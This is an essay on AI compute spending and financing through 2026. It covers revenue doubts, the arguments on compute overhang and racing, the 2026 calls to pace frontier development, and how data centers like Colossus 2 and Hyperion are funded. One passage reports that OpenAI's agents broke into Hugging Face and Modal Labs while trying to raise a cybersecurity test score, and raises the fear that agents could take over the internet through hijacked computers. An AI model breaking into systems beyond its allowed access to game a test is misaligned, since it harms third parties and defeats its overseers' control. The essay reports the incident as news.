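Getting power for a cluster could take longer than constructing the building. Aschenbrenner wrote that money was no longer the main constraint on training clusters, and that people in San Francisco were asking where to find 10 gigawatts. He proposed natural gas, since an efficient gas plant takes about two years to build. He was right about the constraint, but gas proved slower than he hoped. By 2026, buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to six years, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

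Long building times also force companies to bet on revenue they do not yet have. In February 2026, Amodei illustrated this with Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year and had reached about $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, and Anthropic would have to order the computing for that one to two years ahead. If it did so and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026). He therefore planned to buy less than the trend implied.

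### Doubts about revenue

In 2024, OpenAI was collecting more than $3 billion a year in sales and spending about $7 billion, according to the New York Times. At that rate, a single $100 billion site would have cost more than 20 years of sales.

That June, David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, made the best-known calculation of how much revenue the whole AI industry would need. He expected Nvidia to be selling AI chips at a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled this to include the cost of the rest of the data center, then doubled it again because the companies using the chips need a profit margin of their own. This meant AI would have to bring in $600 billion a year. Even with generous assumptions about the large technology companies' AI revenue, Cahn estimated a gap of $500 billion.

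The calculation assumes that one year's chips must pay for themselves within a year, although they last for several. But Cahn was comparing spending that was still rising with very little revenue, and accounting for the chips' longer life would have narrowed the gap without closing it. In its essay on construction, Sequoia left the question open and expected an answer in late 2025 or early 2026, when the new clusters would have produced their first models.

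Altman argued that demand for computing has no natural limit. Most people want one phone, he told Fridman, so a company that makes ten times as many phone chips will not sell ten times as many. Computing is more like energy, because people find more uses for it as the price falls. This is plausible, but the price could still fall too low to cover the cost of building the data centers.

Aschenbrenner based a more specific forecast on OpenAI's annualized revenue, which had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion by early 2025, and a large technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Microsoft could earn that much if a third of Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI assistant. He also noted that Britain invested about 40 percent of a year's output in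 railways during the 1840s, and that telecommunications companies spent nearly $1 trillion between 1996 and 2001. These examples show that an economy can pay for construction on this scale, but many investors in both booms lost their money.

AI revenue has since grown much faster than most skeptics expected, though slightly slower than Aschenbrenner predicted. Microsoft's AI business reached an annual revenue rate of $13 billion in January 2025, and OpenAI reached $10 billion that June, a few months behind his schedule. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of November 2. That is equivalent to $68 billion a year, well over ten times OpenAI's 2024 sales. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

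## Why the attitude changed

The change came in three stages. In 2017 OpenAI's researchers decided they needed much larger computers. In 2020 OpenAI made the first large bet on scaling up a language model. In 2023 and 2024 the whole industry began to buy and plan on a much larger scale. An explanation has to fit these dates and account for why OpenAI, a small charity in 2017, moved before Google, which had far more money and hardware.

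### Evidence and rivals

If evidence that scale works drove the change, the people who had the evidence should have been the first to scale up. OpenAI's history fits this well. Sutskever asked for more GPUs in 2017 while his team was watching its Dota program improve with added machines, and the group that worked out the scaling laws helped design GPT-3. Several of these people later founded Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they recall noticing in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and say that the scaling laws were part of the justification for GPT-3.

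The evidence explains less about what everyone else did. Anyone could read the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results by mid-2020, yet the largest training runs grew only slowly for more than a year afterwards. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI six months before the scaling laws appeared. The evidence seems to have determined what laboratories wanted to buy, but how much they spent and when depended on other things.

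Musk and Altman already feared in 2015 that Google would win, and they responded mainly by bidding for researchers. Their fear came before the belief in large computers, so it cannot explain why that belief arose. But once Sutskever had concluded that hardware limited progress, the same fear became a reason to buy hardware. In his July 2017 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had 600. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

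Rivalry is better at explaining who moved first. A lab that is behind has more to gain from a risky bet than the leader, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started as challengers. Google, the leader, opened a chatbot to the general public only after ChatGPT threatened its position.

Concern about China came up too late to have started the change. On July 21, 2017, nine days after Sutskever had asked for 5,000 GPUs, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". He worried that China would obtain whatever OpenAI developed, which is a better argument for secrecy than for larger clusters. Competition with China has since become a common argument against slowing down.

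### Revenue, ownership and commitments

Revenue cannot explain the first two stages, because OpenAI had no product to sell when its leaders began to plan for billions of dollars. Revenue explains the years after ChatGPT much better. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that investors could in theory increase computing by several orders of magnitude at once, but they do not know what they would earn. They invest a limited amount, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to invest more. This predicts steady growth instead of a single leap, and the hardware cost of leading clusters did grow steadily. The hundred-billion-dollar plans of 2024 relied on expected future revenue, since existing sales could not have paid for them.

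OpenAI's switch from charity to company was mainly a consequence of its new belief about how much computing it needed. OpenAI says it realized this need in early 2017 and decided on a for-profit company late that year. It published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to present the change as unavoidable, but the emails show the same order of events. If the switch had been the main cause of the new attitude, laboratories already inside companies should have moved before OpenAI. Google Brain and DeepMind belonged to one of the world's richest companies, but they did not make the first large bet on language models.

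The switch did affect the size of the budget. Donations could probably have covered GPT-3's final training run, but not the cluster for GPT-4.

Suppliers and investors who have already committed large sums may push for more spending to protect them. This pressure builds only once the sums are large, so it explains nothing about 2017 and little about 2020. Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in September 2016, before Sutskever changed his mind, but it had no large investment to protect then, as it did by 2023. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favor of slower development, describes the two leading companies as driven by market competition and the need to pay off their debts.

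The five causes mattered at different times. Evidence changed what OpenAI wanted, and rivalry made it willing to take the risk before Google did. Its new company structure let it raise the money. ChatGPT then convinced the rest of the industry that such models would sell, and commitments now help keep spending high.

### The case for working at the frontier

Many of the people who drove up spending also thought AI could be extremely dangerous. In March 2023, two weeks before the open letter calling for a pause, Anthropic published the fullest defense of spending heavily on AI despite the danger.

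Anthropic argued that safety research depends on experiments with large models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to learn how safety methods behave as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic concluded that some organization had to put safety first and also work with frontier models.

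Anthropic admitted that an organization like itself might speed up the arrival of the technology it feared. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

The claim about experiments has held up fairly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the risks of those models to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria", but calls current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

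Safety researchers need access to frontier models, but they do not have to own the company that trains the models. Amodei himself now proposes that outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's. This could fail if companies refused, which is a reason to want at least one cooperative company at the frontier.

The argument also sets no limit on spending. Staying at the frontier costs more each year, and a company that succeeds pushes the frontier further out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical response to Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) writes that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

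### The compute overhang argument

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that AI developers could use but don't. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this to the early World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many offices and homes already had computers and modems. Similarly, AI could improve very suddenly if a developer found a use for a large stock of idle chips.

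Altman used this idea in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest to reach AGI soon and then have a slow "takeoff", the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. Short timelines would help, he argued, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Written out in full, the argument is:

One argument holds that it is safer to build AGI soon, using computing as it becomes available. The world's stock of computing grows every year, whether or not AI laboratories use it, so if they hold back, more unused computing will exist when someone finally builds AGI. That would make the takeoff faster and therefore more dangerous, because people would have less time to find and fix problems.

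The first premise is the weakest. It was reasonable in the mid-2010s, when AI laboratories bought so little of the world's computer hardware that buying less would hardly have affected its growth. That changed around the time Altman published the argument. Demand from AI developers soon multiplied Nvidia's data-center revenue, and Nvidia would have made far fewer chips if those developers had bought less.

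Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considered the related argument that if money for hardware grows at a fixed rate, fast progress now means slower progress later. AGI would arrive at the same time, but researchers would have longer to study advanced systems that were not yet catastrophic. Grace found this plausible but thought it could be wrong. Later evidence counts against it, because hardware budgets did not grow at a fixed rate. Successful models attracted more investment, which paid for more chips.

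Altman had published an argument that a large stock of chips makes AGI more dangerous, which is a reason to be wary of making the stock grow faster. A year later, he was seeking enormous investments in new chip plants. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* points out the conflict. In a later comment on the article, its author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. OpenAI had not yet spent this money, but the commitments gave suppliers a reason to expand.

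A larger stock of chips can create an overhang even if developers use all of them. Computing was scarce in 2026, so few useful chips can have been idle, but a company that built AGI could quickly move chips from serving customers to improving the new system. A larger stock would give it more chips to move. Some people also use "overhang" for the difference between the computing needed to build the first AGI and the smaller amount needed by later, more efficient designs. A larger stock makes that kind of overhang more dangerous too.

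Another reader replied that the article had misunderstood the terms, because a slow takeoff is a gradual acceleration that begins earlier. That definition helps explain why someone might want AGI soon, but not how a faster-growing supply of chips would make the acceleration more gradual.

The argument can still support steady use of computing that already exists. It gives no support to raising trillions of dollars to create more.

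### The race argument

People who opposed slowing down often said that a less careful rival would win. Grace tested this reasoning with a simple game. Two players each own ten units and can spend one unit to build AI. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has. If there is no risk of disaster, building is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Grace then assumed that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. Your expected gain or loss is now:

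| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Your best choice is now to copy the other player if the chance of disaster, p, is between 45 and 90 percent. If the other player holds back, building gives you 9 − 20p, which is worse than holding back once p is above 45 percent. If the other player builds, building gives you −1 − 10p and holding back gives you −10, so building is better until p reaches 90 percent. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable in this range.

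Grace stresses that the stakes are invented, but the pattern does not depend on these exact numbers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses different payoffs and gets a similar range, from 51.5 to 92.1 percent, for players who always choose either safe or unsafe development.

Most AI researchers think the risk is much lower than that. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10 percent chance of destroying humanity. In the simple game, people with that belief would race.

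A more detailed model can give the opposite answer. In this model, players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and some of each player's safety work also helps the other. In one of Grace's examples, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety but benefits from half of the other player's safety work. That player's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the rival's victory much safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious, not that this describes the real world.

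A model with more than two teams had already appeared in a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, assumed that a team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on precautions. The winner's level of precautions then determines the chance of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the average payoff for each of n teams:

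> Expected payoff = expected safety × [1 ÷ n + (1 − e) × (n − 1) ÷ n]

Enmity, e, is 0 if a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and 1 if it gains nothing from a rival's safe win. When e is 0.5, the factor in brackets is 0.75 for two teams and 0.6 for five. More teams and more enmity can also reduce safety itself, according to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*.

This result is uncomfortable for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were founded partly out of concern about existing laboratories. Each added a team to the race and brought in more money for chips. The model shows that a new competitor can still do harm even if its founders mean well. But it leaves out the benefits that Anthropic hoped to provide, such as safety methods that rivals could copy, so it cannot show that the world would have been safer without these laboratories.

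Grace also argued that even a delay of a year or two is valuable, because safety research continues, relations between countries may improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. Altman had told Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Grace countered that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The United States banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also lists nuclear power, which suggests that a technology can be held back even after heavy investment.

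Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American models that Chinese companies draw on would then be less capable. This would weaken the argument that American restraint hands the lead to China, though an international agreement would still be needed if Chinese developers could continue on their own.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

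By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its model training as a result. Altman said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

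On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

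Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI was now helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common safety standards and limits on "unchecked" progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempting global coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

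Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. This is some evidence that a frontier laboratory can influence its rivals, since the 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter had achieved nothing comparable. So far, though, the influence has mainly been on what rivals say.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own. But the July statement had cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and a company that acts alone may lose customers to its rivals.

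Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that the companies could start without one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration wanted American laboratories to stay ahead of China. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, ruled out any antitrust exemption.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model prompted by Amodei's essay, helps to explain how companies that had raced for years could sincerely change their minds. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and disaster becomes possible once their capabilities pass a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms are more likely to pace themselves when the risk is higher, when they are more patient, or when safety research advances faster, though even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.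 At intermediate levels of risk, they may pace themselves or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Such expectations depend on what companies know about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and his colleagues, however, had found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a level of precaution only once, so a team that knows a rival is close can only respond by cutting precautions. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can also use information to check whether a rival is keeping its word. Amodei's evaluators would be most useful in that situation.

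Some observers doubted the motives behind the calls. Karpf questioned whether the public should let AI companies regulate themselves. Albergotti suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that an expensive race to build the largest models might not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic would have benefited if its rivals had slowed down while it was ahead.

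There is no public evidence that the four companies cut their spending plans after these statements. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and none of his three steps directly limits what a company may spend on computing. In February he had already planned to order less computing than Anthropic's growth implied, but his reason was the risk of bankruptcy.

Unchanged spending in the first few months would prove little about sincerity. Companies order computing and sign leases years ahead, so they already owed much of what they paid in late 2026. Slower progress could even make these bills harder to pay by reducing revenue growth. Orders for sites due to open in 2028 would be a better test, because companies can still change many of them.

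## 2025 and 2026: what was built and how it was paid for

By November 2026 no AI data center had cost $100 billion. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had cost about half that. It had a computing capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the 100,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the leading sites in mid-2024. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

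This table compares the best-known sites. The power figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other losses add another 20 to 40 percent.

| Site | Running in November 2026 | Cost so far | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 1,260 megawatts | about $48 billion | 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 1,531 megawatts, $58 billion in early 2027 |
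| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon's Project Rainier) | 1,037 megawatts | about $35 billion | 1,925 megawatts in 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | 1.0 million H100-equivalents, 824 megawatts | $31 billion | close to its planned size |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | less than 824 megawatts | – | 2,263 megawatts in mid-2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | under construction | – | 5.2 million H100-equivalents, 2,064 megawatts, $78 billion in late 2029 |

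Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI's pages on individual sites and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI's researchers count cooling units in satellite images and check the result against permits and company disclosures. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The New Carlisle cost is an Epoch AI figure from May, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions.

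The current cost of Colossus 2 is an interpolation. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and $35.8 billion, and projected 1.824 million and $58 billion for early 2027. At 1.5 million, this gives:

> $35.8 billion + (1.5 − 1.112) ÷ (1.824 − 1.112) × $22.2 billion ≈ $48 billion

Van Nieuwerburgh's higher estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt of total site power corresponds to about $49 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, compared with $38 billion in Epoch AI's estimate. Even at the higher price, and with 1.4 times as much power as Epoch AI estimates, Colossus 2 would have cost about $87 billion.

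### Colossus 2 and its tenants

xAI again built quickly by starting from an existing building. Workers began clearing the neighboring land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running by October. By June 2026, 16 months after the clearing began, the site had 946 megawatts of computing hardware. For power, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

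The company does not use all of this capacity itself. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first Colossus and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The maximum yearly rent is about twice what the hardware in the first Colossus had cost by March 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

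Anthropic's other large site is New Carlisle, where Amazon installed its own Trainium2 chips instead of Nvidia's. At the end of 2025, the site had computing capacity equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. Amazon plans to nearly double the site's power from its November 2026 level by 2028.

### What became of Stargate

OpenAI's partners in Stargate, the $500 billion program announced in January 2025, include the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. By September, the partners had added five sites. Their plans, including projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, totaled 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). They expected to have commitments for the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year.

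Abilene was Stargate's first site. Epoch AI estimated that four of its eight buildings were running in March 2026. On November 1, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its figure for the site's capacity from 764,000 to 1.019 million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI had projected for the complete site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's cost at $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate. Money had also been spent at other sites, but almost two years after the announcement, most of Stargate was still a commitment or a plan.

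Oracle, not OpenAI, owns the chips at Abilene, and a company called Crusoe built the site. SoftBank is to own the hardware at two other sites, in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas, and Oracle is to own it at the rest. OpenAI can therefore pay for most of its computing as it uses it, while its partners finance construction.

### The first hundred-billion-dollar site

Amodei had expected clusters costing $100 billion by 2027. Of the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking, only Colossus 2 is due in 2027, at a cost of $58 billion.

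Microsoft's Fairwater is the closest match to the Stargate site that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly planned in 2024. Epoch AI expects Fairwater to be complete in the second quarter of 2028, the year the Stargate site was reportedly due to open. Fairwater would cost about $86 billion at Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, or about $111 billion using Van Nieuwerburgh's figure.

Hyperion may eventually cost more, but its published costs range from $30 billion to over $200 billion. The lowest figure is for the joint venture that will own 2 gigawatts of data center capacity. Buildings and power equipment for that capacity would cost about $26 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, so the $30 billion probably excludes chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* gives a figure of $78 billion, which includes chips. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the most expensive* gives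 a projected cost of more than $200 billion, none of which should be counted as spent, for the whole campus, which is to have ten gas-fired power plants generating over 7 gigawatts. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $200 billion would buy almost 5 gigawatts, the size Altman proposed at the White House in 2024.

### What the companies spend

Together, the largest technology companies spend far more than $100 billion a year, but they spread it over many sites. The combined capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet was about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Capex grew by an average of about 33 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, and if the projections are right, it will roughly double in 2026. The totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

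OpenAI's spending has grown faster for longer. Greg Brockman, now its president, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, compared with roughly $30 million in 2017, as Bloomberg Law reported. The average yearly growth factor over the nine years is:

> ($50 billion ÷ $30 million)^(1 ÷ 9) ≈ 2.3

The 2017 figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's tax filing, but halving it would raise the factor only to 2.5. The bill covers serving customers as well as research and training, so it does not measure what OpenAI's models cost to train.

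OpenAI has also published the power capacity of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI converted it into computing capacity:

| End of year | Power capacity | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

Power tripled each year, and computing capacity grew about fourfold because newer chips perform more computation per watt. The figures probably exclude the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including those computers might raise them by a quarter.

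Brockman's forecast fits these numbers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.9 gigawatts in 2026, which implies nearly 6 gigawatts by December. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI were for 5 to 6 gigawatts.

Anthropic has smaller bills, but it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That equals 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Some payments run until 2045, and $213.8 billion depends on contractual conditions or is subject to termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $681.6 billion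 equals ten years of revenue at that rate.

Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing from its multi-year deals. It plans to replace the short-notice capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure. Long contracts would save it money as long as its customers keep needing the computing.

### Why cash flow no longer suffices

The five large companies used to bring in enough to cover their combined capex from operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates after running costs. Their projected capex for 2026 exceeds their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they would need outside money even if they spent nothing on dividends or acquisitions.

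Large technology companies can borrow in their own names, and they sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. But the price of insuring their debt against default rose, especially for companies with weaker credit ratings, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Under a lease, the developer does the borrowing, as Sequoia described in 2024. In a March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that the hyperscalers have $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion is off their balance sheets. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers need for computing between 2025 and 2028.

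The labs benefit indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so a lender might hesitate to finance a 20-year building based only on their promise to pay. If a hyperscaler signs the lease and sells them computing power, the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit instead.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta went beyond an ordinary lease at Hyperion. Van Nieuwerburgh uses the deal as his main example, and the arrangement has four steps:

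1. Meta, which had owned the whole project, sold 80 percent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
2. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025.
3. Meta will rent the entire campus in five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. The rent will repay the bonds.
4. Meta can leave part or all of the campus at each renewal. The venture then offers that part for sale, and if the price is below a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

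The deal uses special-purpose companies, which exist only for this transaction and keep its debts separate from the partners' own. Because Meta holds a minority stake, it does not have to report the venture's $27 billion in debt as its own. Current accounting rules also let Meta leave both the later rents and the guarantee off its balance sheet, because it is not yet certain which it will have to pay. But Meta will certainly owe one or the other, so its reported debt understates what it has promised to pay.

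Beignet pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. An extra percentage point on $27 billion comes to $5.4 billion over 20 years, which Meta will pay through higher rent. In return, Meta can keep its credit rating and the high share price that investors give software companies. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks keeping the high share price is worth much more than the extra interest.

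Suppose demand for AI collapses and Meta leaves in 2033. If, to use invented figures, the guaranteed minimum were $25 billion and the campus sold for $10 billion, Meta would owe $15 billion. Meta's shareholders would therefore bear most of the loss, and the bondholders would face serious losses only if Meta could not pay. Its ability to pay would depend on its finances at the time, which might be poor if demand for data centers had collapsed.

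Without such a guarantee, the owners and lenders would have much less protection. A venture with $30 billion in assets and $27 billion in debt has only $3 billion of its owners' money. A 10 percent fall in the value of the assets would erase the owners' stake, and the lenders would bear any further loss. More typical projects borrow 70 to 80 percent of the value of their assets, so their owners can absorb a fall of 20 to 30 percent.

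Banks would take part of the losses. In an interview on a Brookings Institution podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that such structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold about half of it, according to 许's Chinese account, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. Private lenders and other investors hold the rest.

### Borrowing against Anthropic's chips

Investors have begun to finance chips in a similar way, although chips lose value much faster than buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs without buying them. A special-purpose company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It draws the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so it never borrows far in advance of receiving the hardware that secures the debt.

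Senior lenders provide $30 billion and junior lenders the other $4.5 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, the senior lenders are repaid first from the proceeds from the chips, and the chip company Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom accepts this risk because it profits from the sale of TPUs. The junior lenders are repaid last and have no guarantee, so they charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the senior debt.

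If Anthropic defaulted just after the company had borrowed the full amount, nobody wanted the lease, and the chips sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would get all of it. Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion, and the junior lenders would lose their whole investment. Broadcom could instead take over the lease and look for another customer.

The lenders depend on five years of rent because the chips will be worth little afterwards. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used for training clusters, the chips would then be worth about a fifth of their original value.

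To house Anthropic's chips, project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. They will lease the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will provide it to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt.

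Investors have promised or lent a total of almost $50 billion for this program. Anthropic announced it in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders were willing to lend on the expectation that the company would grow, but mostly with backing from Broadcom or Google.

These guarantees make the suppliers' finances depend on their customers'. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data center capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell through early 2032, according to Chicago Booth. In a downturn, Nvidia would lose chip sales while also having to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

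### Railways and telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI construction will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. He puts railway investment at about 2.2 percent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, and investment in the internet and fiber-optic boom at about 1.1 percent. On these figures, the AI boom would be more than one and a half times the size of the railway boom as a share of GDP, and more than three times the size of the internet and fiber-optic boom.

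The railway and telecoms figures cover money already spent, but most of the AI figure is projected. The projection assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, compared with the roughly 57 gigawatts the country has today. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $7.5 trillion. Much of the remainder is early spending on projects that would open after 2032. If developers built only half of what is projected, AI investment would average about 1.8 percent of GDP, somewhat less than railway investment did.

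Faster economic growth would also lower the percentage, though not by much. In the podcast interview, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that even with real growth of 4 percent a year, the average would still be about 3 percent of GDP.

The five companies are projected to spend $800 billion in 2026, or about 2.4 percent of US GDP, though some of that pays for construction abroad.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI investors could lose money as many railway and telecoms investors did, even if what they build is useful. He told Columbia Business School that in large construction booms investors often borrow too much, and then "a bunch of these investments go bust". AI is riskier for lenders because most of the money buys computing equipment, which becomes outdated within a few years, whereas a railway line is still usable if traffic takes decades to grow.

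### The case that this is a bubble

The amount of revenue needed is the strongest reason to suspect a bubble. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI industry must earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to give investors their expected return, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). That is more than 3 percent of the world's current economic output. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn around $100 billion a year, and revenue would have to grow roughly 80 percent a year to reach the target.

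Chipmakers and hyperscalers also invest in AI labs, which then promise to buy chips or computing from them. The Bank for International Settlements warned that the terms of these deals are often poorly disclosed and that companies might pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). If a lab pays for computing with its supplier's investment, the supplier's sales are weak evidence that customers want the lab's product.

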